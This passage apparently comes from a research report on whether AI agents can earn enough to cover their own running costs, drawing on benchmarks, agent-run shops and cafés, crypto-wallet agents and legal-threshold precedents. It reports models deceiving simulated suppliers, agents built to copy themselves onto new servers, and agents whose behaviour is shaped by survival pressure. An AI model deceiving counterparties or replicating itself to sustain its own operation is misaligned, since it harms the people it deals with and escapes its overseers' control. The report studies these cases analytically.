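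Profits in the simulation fell when agents had to compete. Andon Labs ran three newer models alone and then in the same location, where they sold to the same customers. It reports the average final balances in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Alone | Competing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
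| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

This fits the second section's argument about competition, though the evidence comes from only three sellers and four games.

All three models also deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Real suppliers could refuse further orders, demand payment in advance or sue. If the simulated suppliers reacted less strongly, part of these balances came from behaviour that would cost an agent money in practice.

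An agent also has to earn more than a cheaper program would. *AutoVend* (2026) extends the vending task to a network of machines that share a warehouse, where every restocking trip costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple program that reordered stock according to fixed rules. Such a program costs almost nothing to run, so an owner would have no reason to pay for those four agents' inference, even if they covered their costs.

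### Agents that run out of energy

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, put six agents running on GPT or DeepSeek models in a simulated world for 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy. Running costs took 3 units a day, plus 0.08 units for each model call, and an agent that reached zero dropped out. Agents could create energy only by solving cybersecurity puzzles. Three new puzzles appeared each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and software checked the answers.

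Zhang and Shang tested whether agents would develop economic relationships without being told to. The agents lent each other energy, gave it away, and traded votes for access to the puzzles. In the 12 main worlds, agents that had too little energy for the next day's charge received 34 transfers, 32 of which were large enough to cover it.

The researchers then changed the rules in four other worlds so that running out of energy had no consequences. Transfers fell to one, compared with 41 in the matched worlds where energy mattered, but the agents kept competing for the puzzles. In a separate test, removing the instruction to survive had little effect on how often agents rescued each other. Needing energy to keep running changed the agents' behaviour more than the wording of their goals did, which supports the concern that ongoing costs can shape what an agent does.

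Across the 12 main worlds, the agents earned 944 units and were charged about 3,840 for 18,349 model calls and 791 days of operation. Their earnings covered about a quarter of these charges, so they lived mostly on their starting energy. The average agent survived 11 days, while one that did nothing would have lasted 12. The agents submitted only 89 answers, but 62 were correct, so they failed mainly because they attempted too few puzzles.

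The agents received this energy only because the experimenters had programmed the world to create it, not because anyone wanted the puzzles solved, so it wasn't income. The experimenters also chose the charge for each model call, which was the same however much text the model read or wrote. If the rewards had been a little over four times as large, the same answers would have covered all the charges. Whether agents break even in such a world depends on the numbers its designers choose, so the experiment can't show whether they would break even in a market.

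### Finding customers

In all of these tests, the experimenters supply either the work or the customers. An RLI agent receives a brief and all the files it needs, while the freelancers behind those projects had to win their clients. They had completed 89 earlier jobs on average and earned more than $23,000 on the freelance platform Upwork, a record that a new agent would lack. A client might also refuse to pay an unknown program a professional's price for work of the same quality.

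Looking for work costs money too. If each job application used 50 cents of inference and one in twenty succeeded, the agent would spend $10 to win each job. At Fable 5's success rate, it would spend about $63 on applications for every job that a client accepted and paid for. The agent could afford that on a $600 project, but it is almost a third of the median price of $200.

The RLI also leaves out jobs that require talking to the client, working in a team, or waiting to see results, as in search-engine marketing. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the RLI and two similar tests in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* They expect AI that scores higher to be more useful, but they think the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even a very high score would not mean that AI could do a whole digital job. Whether a self-supporting agent gets paid depends largely on the work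 these tests leave out, such as agreeing on what the client wants and handling complaints.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. Eight of the businesses on its page, including a funeral-programme printer and a translation service, had made a total of 11 sales and lost $1,142. The translation service had made one sale and lost $104. These businesses may need more time, and a few losses don't rule out an occasional large success. But these models had to attract every customer themselves, whereas the models in the vending simulation started with a machine that customers already used.

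Where real figures exist for both revenue and inference costs, the margin between them can be very thin. A real shop run by Claude models had taken in $17,194 by late June 2026 and spent $15,744 on tokens, according to accounts reproduced by AI Engineer (2026), a conference site. That left $1,450 to pay for stock, rent and all other expenses.

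## Deployed agents and freelance markets: what has been earned in practice

A few operators have given agents real money and expected them to cover their costs. To judge whether an agent did, we need to know its revenue, its inference bill, and what any unpaid human help would have cost. Operators usually don't report all three.

### Two shops and a café

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the vending simulation, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its instructions, which the programmer Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, which Anthropic called Claudius, lost money. Staff talked it into discounts, and it sold tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

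Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in a second phase, newer models and better tools largely eliminated the weeks with a negative profit margin. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius research prices and delivery times before answering a request, which raised its prices and made its promises more realistic. The shop also expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic published the profits only as charts and didn't mention the cost of inference. Some of that inference can't have earned anything, because Claudius and a second agent acting as its chief executive sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence".

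People also did a lot of work for the shop. Andon Labs built the equipment and stocked the shelves, Claudius had to check with a human before buying anything, and staff stepped in when customers tricked the agents. In one message, the chief executive praised a day's revenue of $408.75 as 208% of target, so the target was about $197. At the 50% margin it demanded, a day on target would leave about $98 after paying for stock. Two hours of paid help at an illustrative $30 an hour would take $60 of that.

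The customers were Anthropic's own employees, who by then had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals. But when Wall Street Journal reporters got a machine of their own, they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Andon Labs has since moved on to businesses that serve the public. Fortune (2026) describes the premise as having no human decision-makers, although people still do the physical work. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card, two human employees and a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026.

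Thirteen days later, an advertising post in the agent's voice on the shop's website, *On Running a Real Business*, claimed that revenue was growing. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna promised a profit within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report, gives an early loss of about $13,000 and Luna's estimate that the shop would break even at about $500 a day.

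If the $500 refers to sales, it is too low. Rent is $250 a day, and one employee working eight hours at $20 an hour would cost another $160. If half the price of each item goes to the supplier, $500 of sales leaves $250, which covers only the rent.

This seems to be the Claude-run shop whose accounts ended the previous section. If so, it took in a little over $200 a day up to late June and spent about $200 a day on tokens, nearly as much as on rent. Cutting the token bill tenfold would save $180 a day, but rent and one employee would still cost about twice what the shop takes in. In September, Slashdot relayed the account of an SFGate reporter who visited and found no customers and a shop losing money fast.

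The Stockholm café is a similar case with a different model. Landymore (2026), drawing on Associated Press reporting, writes in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona a budget of $21,000. In about a month, the café took in $5,700 and Mona spent more than $16,000. Andon Labs hoped that much of the spending was one-off setup costs. It is unclear whether the $16,000 includes inference.

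Mona's mistakes included ordering 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes for a menu that didn't use them. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited amount of text the model can hold at once, since the agent forgets an order once the record of it drops out. An operator who trims an agent's history to save on input tokens may therefore spend more on unnecessary supplies.

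Seven months after opening, a Stockholm café run by an AI agent called Mona was still losing money. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. Ten customers spending $7 each would bring in $70, less than a barista's wages for the day, so even free inference would not make the café profitable with so few customers.

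### Agents that stop when their balance runs out

Other operators have made an agent's survival depend on its balance. In February 2026, Conway Research released Automaton, open-source software for an agent that holds its own cryptocurrency wallet. According to its documentation, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to February 18, 2026* (2026) repeated the maker's claim that this was the first AI to earn its own existence, by trading on prediction markets, selling products and calling businesses. The claim is promotional, and none of these sources gives an earnings figure.

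Hong Kong Commercial Daily's *AI 推進「自主經濟」前夜* (2026) describes how an Automaton sorts itself into one of four levels according to its balance. As the balance falls, the agent switches to a cheaper model and does less, and at zero it stops. A successful agent can open a new server, fund a wallet for a copy of itself, and leave the copy to survive on its own.

An agent that switches to a cheaper model when it is short of money can end up worse off. Suppose the better model costs $1 per attempt at a job and succeeds 20% of the time, so each success costs $5 on average. If the cheaper model costs 10 cents per attempt but succeeds only 1% of the time, each success costs $10 on average. The agent's money lasts for more attempts with the cheaper model, but produces half as many successes on average.

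Conway Research's creator also wrote that he had bought more servers to house these agents. No published accounts show whether the agents' payments cover the cost of those servers. If they don't, he is subsidising the agents. Cybernews first reported experts' doubts about whether an Automaton can make a steady profit without human intervention, and Hong Kong Commercial Daily repeated them.

A platform called build or die publishes better numbers, although it does so to attract customers. Each agent pays for its inference, server time and transaction fees from a deposit, and can earn money by selling small online services to people or other programs. When the deposit reaches zero, the owner has 24 hours to add money before the platform shuts the agent down. The platform's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026) claims that many agents earn money and that an agent that covers its costs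 can run indefinitely.

The platform's own figures for April 2026 suggest the opposite. The eight highest-spending public agents had spent a total of $51.73 in 37 days, or about 17 cents a day each. Three of them also appear on the platform's list of paid services, where customers had made 71 calls at 1 cent each. Those three had therefore earned 71 cents, while spending $18.79.

Each of the eight agents' deposits is $15 plus some cents. For the three agents on both lists, the extra cents almost exactly match the number of paid calls: 31 cents and 32 calls, 20 and 20, 19 and 19. If the extra cents are revenue, the eight agents together earned about $1.02, or 2% of what they spent.

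The busiest agent, which tracks transfers between cryptocurrency networks, earned 32 cents and spent $6.96. Its costs would have to fall about 22-fold for it to break even on the same sales. If all its costs fell as fast as the cost of inference, that would take a little over a year at Roodman and Bye's rate of thirteenfold a year, or six years at 40% a year. An agent that sells less than one call a day could then pass a test that compares only revenue with cost.

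An agent that uses a stronger model needs much more revenue to sustain itself. The platform estimates that a heavily used agent on Claude Opus or GPT-5 can cost $200 to $2,000 a month, so it would need at least 20,000 one-cent sales a month to cover its costs. build or die's *paid-apijj* describes an agent using Opus 4.6 that had less than a day of funds left after six rounds of activity.

### Seventy-nine days and fifty dollars

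The most detailed account from a single agent is samiopenlife's 2026 blog post, *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, which describes 79 days on an inference budget of $30 a day. The only income was $50 from one client, who wanted a bot built in the second week. No one has audited these figures, and the post includes an appeal for donations and an advertisement for a $5 collection of essays. The $2,370 is the daily budget multiplied by the number of days, so actual spending may have been different.

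The agent had tried five ways of finding readers or customers:

| Channel | What happened |
|---|---|
| dev.to, a site for programmers' articles | The site banned the account after about 30 days |
| Zenn, a Japanese technical site | The site suspended the account |
| Qiita, another such site | Limits on posting made it impractical |
| NEAR Agent Market, a jobs marketplace | Clients rejected every bid |
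| ClawGig, a listing service for agents | No jobs came |

All five failed within 40 days. Inference would have had to cost about 47 times less for the $50 to cover it, but cheaper inference wouldn't have restored the banned accounts or brought in clients. If this account of events is accurate, the agent had no working source of revenue in the second half of the period and could have cut its losses most by shutting down.

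### Gifts and speculation

Truth Terminal, the richest AI agent on record, earned almost nothing by working. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher from New Zealand, created it by training an open-weight Llama model on strange conversations between chatbots, and gave it an account on X in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen liked it and sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. That October, someone unconnected with Ayrey created a cryptocurrency called GOAT based on a joke the agent kept making. Truth Terminal promoted GOAT, and the coin's price rose until all the coins together were worth more than $1 billion on paper.

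Admirers sent GOAT coins to the agent's wallet, and within weeks its holdings were worth more than $1 million. The agent had no customers. The first payment and the coins were gifts, and the coins' value depended on speculators continuing to buy. Selling a large holding of a thinly traded coin also pushes its price down, so a sale could never have raised the coins' full paper value. Ayrey had a say in what the agent posted and helped manage its affairs.

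Andreessen's gift alone would have paid samiopenlife's $30 daily budget for four and a half years. Truth Terminal could therefore run far longer than any of the other agents here without selling anything. It would qualify as self-sustaining only under a test that counts gifts, and not just payment for work, as revenue.

### How many would pass

The table sorts these cases by where the money came from. In each case except Truth Terminal, a sponsor or owner put up the starting money.

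| Source of income | Case | Income | Known costs | Inference counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales with unpaid human help | Project Vend, second phase | Shown only in charts | Shown only in charts | Not mentioned |
| Sales in a real shop | Stockholm café, first month | $5,700 | More than $16,000 | Unclear |
| Work sold online | samiopenlife, 79 days | $50 | About $2,370 | Yes |
| Services sold to other programs | Eight agents on build or die, 37 days | About $1 | $51.73 | Yes |
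| Gifts and speculation | Truth Terminal, 2024 | $50,000, plus coins worth over $1 million on paper | Not published | Not published |

None of these cases has been shown to fund itself when only payment for work counts as revenue. Project Vend came closest, because its sales exceeded the price of its stock in most weeks. It might still fall short if Anthropic charged the shop for inference and paid people to stock the shelves.

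These cases are a poor sample of all agents. Owners have little reason to write about an agent that loses $40, while people selling a platform or a coin have a strong reason to advertise a success. The build or die snapshot covers only the agents that had spent the most, so an agent that ran out of money in its first week would not appear. Most of the agents we hear about lose money, and for both reasons the rest have probably done worse.

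Some failures do get publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except as marketing for Andon Labs. Andon Labs' founders told Observer that they wanted to improve their tests by finding out what the agent can't handle. A company like that gains from a loss that makes a good story, and the attention also brings in customers that an unknown shop wouldn't get.

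The bias can also work in the opposite direction. Someone whose agent makes money by trading or fraud has good reason to keep quiet, because publicity would attract competitors or the police. A few profitable agents could therefore be missing from these records. We can't estimate from this evidence what share of agents support themselves, but no one has publicly documented one that does so by selling honest work.

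### What buyers pay freelancers

Agents that sell their work compete with freelancers, so the freelance market is the best place to look for the effect of cheap AI on pay. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied freelancers on Upwork before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They compared occupations that the chatbot affects strongly, such as writing and editing, with occupations that it affects less. The more affected freelancers got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than they otherwise would have.

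Earnings fell more than the number of jobs, which suggests that pay per job dropped by about 3%. This is a rough inference because the mix of jobs may also have changed. Strong past performance did not protect freelancers, and there were signs that the best ones lost the most.

Larger effects appear in the number of jobs on offer. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found in *Who Is AI Replacing?* that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing and coding work had fallen 21% relative to those for jobs that need manual skills. Image-generating models reduced advertisements for image work by 17%. The remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and offered higher pay.

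Average pay can rise while pay for the same work falls. Suppose a platform lists eight simple jobs at $50 and two hard ones at $200, so the average is $80. AI then takes half of the simple jobs, and pay for the other four drops to $40 each. The average rises to $93, although freelancers earn 20% less for each simple job. To separate changes in pay from changes in the mix of jobs, researchers would need to track the price of the same kind of job over time, much as Zhu's index tracks the price of tokens at a fixed level of ability.

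*Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) sorted job advertisements into 116 groups by skill. In groups where a chatbot can replace a person, such as writing and translation, demand fell 20% to 50% below its earlier trend, and short jobs fell most. Demand for people who could build chatbots nearly tripled. Short, self-contained jobs are also the easiest for an agent to deliver, so demand fell most for the work best suited to agents.

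The researchers in these three studies examined the arrival of AI tools but did not track their price. They can show that demand fell when capable models became available, but not that pay keeps falling each time inference gets cheaper. Their data come mostly from the first year or two after ChatGPT's release, before agents could do much on their own.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used payments data from a large American expense-management platform to track what firms spent on freelance marketplaces and AI model providers from 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. Firms that had relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT adopted AI earlier than firms that had hardly used them, and cut their spending on freelancers. By the end of the period, AI's share of spending had risen by 0.8 percentage points more among the quarter of firms that had relied on freelancers most than among the quarter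 that had relied on them least.

The most exposed firms spent about 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending. If AI now does the same work, a job that once cost $200 would cost about $6 in model fees, and an independent agent could charge little more than that.

The 3-cent figure probably understates the cost of replacing a freelancer because it leaves out the time employees spend writing prompts and checking results. Some firms may also have stopped buying the work, and their savings would make AI look cheaper than it is. The result fits the argument about competition in the second section, but it measures a change in budgets, not the price of a finished job.

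Much of the money spent on AI work never reaches an agent that sells its own services. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that in an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed adults, conducted with the polling company Ipsos, one in five US workers said they now use AI for work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. These workers pay a model company, often through an employer's subscription. To sell the same work, an agent has to offer something they can't get by asking a chatbot directly.

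### Is there enough work for the agents?

The supply of agents may soon grow much faster than the work available. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents the chips produced through 2027 could run, counting one continuously running model session as one agent. They calculated the number of processors from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, then multiplied it by the number of agents each processor can run at once.

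The result is 33 to 171 million agents running the most capable current models. Because they can work nights and weekends, they would supply as many hours a week as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model.

These are estimates of capacity, and some of the chips may arrive late because data centres take time to build. Companies will also use many chips for training and research. If only a fifth of the capacity went to paid work, the most capable models would supply as many hours of work as 28 to 140 million employees, which is still comparable to the American knowledge workforce.

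Agent hours are a weak measure of work done. When Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers, it warned against concluding that 7 million people would lose their jobs, because current models can't do everything that people do. There can therefore be a surplus of agent hours and a shortage of people for work that agents do badly.

Li and Bye also compared this supply with revenue. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. If a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at today's prices, revenue would be $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. They call demand the key uncertainty, since the extra supply could lead to a glut of agents.

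Customers would have to spend 2.6 to 5.3 times as much as the trend implies, or prices would have to fall by a similar factor. At Roodman and Bye's rate, the cost of a given level of performance drops that much in only five to eight months. But part of that drop comes from models that need less computing, which let the same chips run more agents, so cheaper inference can add to a glut as well as absorb it.

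A glut of inference capacity would lower an agent's inference bill, but the agent would compete with millions of others running on the same cheap capacity. The agents most likely to cover their costs would be those with steady customers, which neither samiopenlife nor the agents in the build or die snapshot had found.

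## Legal thresholds that technology or inflation overtook

A law that singled out self-funding agents would contain a monetary test, and inference prices would keep falling after it passed. Lawmakers have faced similar problems with fixed numbers in rules on exports, banking, mergers and, more recently, AI. The older rules have been in force long enough to show what happens when conditions change but the number stays the same.

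### Export limits on computers

During the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell powerful computers to certain countries. The government wanted to keep such machines away from potential adversaries and states that might use them to develop nuclear weapons, while letting the computer industry compete elsewhere. It measured power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which exporters calculated from a machine's specifications.

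In February 1994, the Commerce Department raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994). Five years later, ordinary desktop computers ran at about 1,300 MTOPS, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (1999), officials said that laptops exceeding the 2,000 MTOPS limit that applied to some buyers would go on sale by mail order that autumn. The Commerce Secretary showed reporters a PlayStation that the existing rules would have covered.

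Presidents Clinton and Bush then raised the limits five times in two and a half years. The table gives the level, in MTOPS, above which buyers in a group of countries including China, Russia, India and Pakistan needed an individual licence.

| Announced | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 1999 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
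| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the export control threshold had been revised seven times since 1993 and had risen nearly a thousandfold. That is about 2.4-fold a year.

The President could change the limits by regulation, but a 1998 law made him justify some increases to Congress and then wait six months. This applied to increases in the level at which a seller had to give the government ten days' notice of a sale. In the autumn of 1999, a company selling a mail-order laptop to a buyer in India might therefore still have had to give notice. The increase announced in August 2000 took half a year to take effect and was replaced 22 days later. According to *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (2001), the notice level rose to 28,000 MTOPS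 on 26 February 2001 and to 85,000 on 20 March. By then Congress had cut the wait to 60 days.

The administration, which was arguing to change the limits, estimated in 1999 that leaving them alone would cost American companies nearly $4 billion in sales over four years. The limits also imposed smaller burdens. *High Performance Computers* (2002), a Commerce Department report, records that in fiscal 2001 the department approved 32 licences for these machines and returned 39 applications without a decision, most often because the sale didn't need a licence. Exporters may also have had trouble keeping up with the rules.

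The government raised the limits because it couldn't police products that sold by the hundred thousand a month. The threshold had originally been based on military danger, but it came to depend on what officials thought they could control. Fast computers were still as useful to weapons designers as before. John Hamre, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, told reporters in 1999 that engineers had designed the Stealth fighter on the equivalent of a 100-MTOPS machine, and that a slower computer just takes longer.

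Raising a threshold too early can be as much of a mistake as raising it too late. In 2002, the auditors objected to the increase to 190,000 MTOPS. Defense officials told them that the figure was based on the market rather than the machines' military uses. Computers at or below that level could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing needs. The government had justified the increase by predicting that ten companies would soon sell such machines widely, but only one was making them. Commerce had relied on information from industry and said it lacked the resources for its own study. The State Department replied that control was futile because buyers could link smaller computers together, but a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that linked machines were not as capable.

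### When the measure itself wears out

MTOPS was also becoming a bad measure. In the White House's *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (2001), Rudy DeLeon of the Defense Department said that his staff had noticed the problem eighteen months earlier and had looked for a better way to control hardware but found none. The government replaced the measure in April 2006, nearly seven years after DeLeon's staff noticed the problem.

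The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced a formula that overstated the scientific power of cheap chips by as much as a factor of two. The old formula gave credit for short, low-precision calculations, which these chips could do quickly for sound and video. The new formula counts only high-precision arithmetic and multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised designs that worried the military most, and by 0.3 for others. Two machines with the same raw speed can therefore differ threefold in official performance.

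The new measure, weighted trillions of operations per second, needed its own threshold, and officials set it at 0.75. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that they had not documented why they chose that level over others. Of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed under strict conditions since 2002, 28 would no longer need a licence. The new threshold also became outdated, and in June 2016 the President sent Congress a report supporting a higher one, according to a summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

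Regulators also failed to update some copies of the old number. A separate section of the export rules, on how officials handled licence applications, set a limit of 500 MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in 2006 that it had "repeatedly overlooked" this figure while raising the main one.

The government deliberately kept the old limit of 6 MTOPS, about the speed of a 1980s Intel 386 processor, for countries such as Iran, Libya and North Korea. By 2002 almost any computer exceeded it. The outdated limit still suited the policy, which officials themselves called a virtual embargo.

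### Cash reports and merger notices

American banks and casinos must report any customer who moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) traces the figure to a Treasury regulation of 1972. Congress had asked for reports highly useful to investigators and left the amount to the Treasury, which has never adjusted it for inflation. An adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, so the rule now covers much smaller transactions, in real terms, than its drafters had in mind.

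Institutions filed about 167 million of these reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. With an inflation-adjusted threshold, they would have filed at least 90% fewer, a reduction of some 150 million. Law enforcement agencies looked up only about 5.4% of the reports in the Treasury's database over that period, but many agencies still regard the reports as an important source, and nobody can know in advance which ones an investigator will need. The number of reports has also grown because Congress and the Treasury extended the duty to more kinds of business.

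The Treasury set the threshold by regulation and could have changed it the same way, without a new law. In a law enacted in January 2021, Congress ordered it to review the threshold and report within a year. According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee complained in September 2026 that the report was five years overdue (four years and eight months, by the statutory deadline). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the department was working on an increase that would take account of how long a bank had known its customer. A House bill would raise the threshold to $30,000, less than half of what would match inflation. According to LegisTrack's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2025), the bill would also require an update every five years in line with consumer prices. It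 was in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2025).

Merger law avoids this problem by adjusting its thresholds every year. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and wait before completing it, so that officials can examine the effect on competition. The law requires the FTC to revise the notification thresholds according to the change in gross national product, the total income of the country's residents (FTC, 2026). The main threshold, originally $50 million, rose 5.93% from $126.4 million in 2025 to $133.9 million in February 2026, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Revises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026* (2026).

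The choice of index determines what a threshold holds constant. The merger threshold is tied to national product, which grows with output as well as prices, so it rises faster than inflation in most years and keeps catching deals that are large relative to the economy. Consumer prices would be a better index for the cash rule if the aim is to catch payments with the same purchasing power as in 1972.

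### Training compute in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", including testing the models and reporting serious incidents. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Training compute is a convenient stand-in for ability because developers can estimate it before they train a model, while testers can measure ability only afterwards and often disagree about it.

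The presumption can go wrong in both directions, because the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones of its day. As chips get cheaper, developers of middling models will use 10^25 operations, and the rule will catch models that are no longer near the frontier. It will also miss models it was meant to catch, because better training methods will reduce the operations needed to reach a given ability. DeepSeek trained V3 with a tenth of the computing of the next best open model. A similar saving would bring a model from 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the European threshold, to a fifth of the threshold. The count also leaves out the computing a model uses when it runs, although reasoning models get much of their ability that way.

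The European Commission can change the figure by delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Act lists improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons for a change. The developer of a model above the threshold may argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users. Because the Commission can designate models individually, it can tolerate a somewhat outdated threshold.

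California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the European figure. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, fall only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This test measures the company's revenue, not what any one agent earns.

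The compute figure can fail in the same ways as the European one. The revenue figure isn't indexed to inflation, so its real value will slowly fall, but at 4% annual inflation it would take almost 18 years to halve. Companies will probably pass it much sooner because the AI business is growing. That may not be a fault if the legislature wanted to spare firms that can't afford compliance, since a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford it.

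From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and send the legislature its recommended changes, but changing the definitions still requires a new law.

### Who changes the number, and how fast it moves

| Threshold | How it changes | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Merger notices | Yearly formula | Adjusted every year |
| Computer exports | President, after a report to Congress for some levels | Seven revisions from 1993 to 2002, then a new measure in 2006 |
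| Cash reports | Treasury regulation | Unchanged since 1972 |
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Too new to judge |
| SB 53 | Legislature, after a yearly review | First review due by January 2027 |

The power to amend a threshold does little unless someone has a reason to use it. The Treasury had the power to change the cash threshold for half a century but left it alone, even after Congress set a deadline for a review. The computer limits also had a review schedule, and in *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors*, Clinton (2000) recalled telling his advisers in July 1999 to review the technology every six months. Increases followed in February 2000, August 2000 and January 2001.

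The difference may lie in who bore the cost of the outdated threshold. Computer makers were losing sales and had a coalition to complain for them. In *U.S. Computer Industry Endorses New Export Control Proposal*, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports called one of the increases a "short-term fix" that new chips would soon make obsolete, and the 2002 increase began with a letter from the same group. Banks also complained, but an unnecessary report costs little compared with a lost sale, and the agencies that receive the reports don't pay for them.

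Pressure from industry gets legal thresholds updated, but mostly in the direction industry prefers. The 2002 increase, which the auditors thought premature, is an example. A compute threshold for AI could be biased the same way, because developers just above it will ask regulators to raise it, while a developer whose capable model falls below it has no reason to ask them to lower it.

Automatic indexing removes the lobbying. In 1999 a reporter asked why the government didn't index the computer limits, and Hamre answered that the Defense Department had opposed it because people needed to judge what each advance meant for security. Indexing would have saved companies months of waiting, but a formula tied to MTOPS would have kept producing new limits after MTOPS could no longer be used to distinguish dangerous machines from ordinary ones.

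Indexing a threshold to general prices is also much easier than indexing it to the cost of inference. General prices change by a few per cent a year, almost always upwards, and governments publish an accepted measure of inflation. Inflation took 51 years to make the cash threshold about seven times too low. A fixed sum would buy seven times as much inference after about nine months at the thirteenfold yearly fall that Roodman and Bye estimate, or after about four years at the 40% yearly fall that Zhu finds for tokens. If a legislature wrote the faster rate into a formula and the slower one turned out to be right, the threshold would be wrong by a factor of about sixty after two years.

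The computer limits are the closer precedent because technology drove them, they moved 2.4-fold a year, and experts disputed the measure. But officials could count on ordinary computers getting faster. Whether an agent covers its own costs also depends on its income. If pay for its work falls along with the price of inference, drafters can't be sure which way the threshold will move.

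## How a self-funding threshold would drift, and how it could be recalibrated

No published law, bill, treaty draft or company safety framework appears to set a threshold based on what an AI agent earns, spends or has left over. The closest official wording is in the first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, which listed abilities that could make a model dangerous without extra safeguards. One of these, "Autonomy level 1", described a model that can acquire resources on its own and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware. Such a model would have to pay the rent, but Google didn't specify an amount or a period. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) no longer includes autonomy among its risk domains, which cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned models.

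*The AI Risk Spectrum* counts making money to fund operations as one element of autonomous replication but doesn't give an amount. California's $500 million figure refers to the developer's revenue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets its limits in computing operations because these are relatively easy to define and measure.

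A self-funding threshold stated in money is therefore hypothetical. A drafter could define it as a fixed sum, a break-even condition, a test of earning ability, or a surplus large enough to pay for a copy of the agent. Cheaper inference would affect each of these differently.

### A fixed monthly sum

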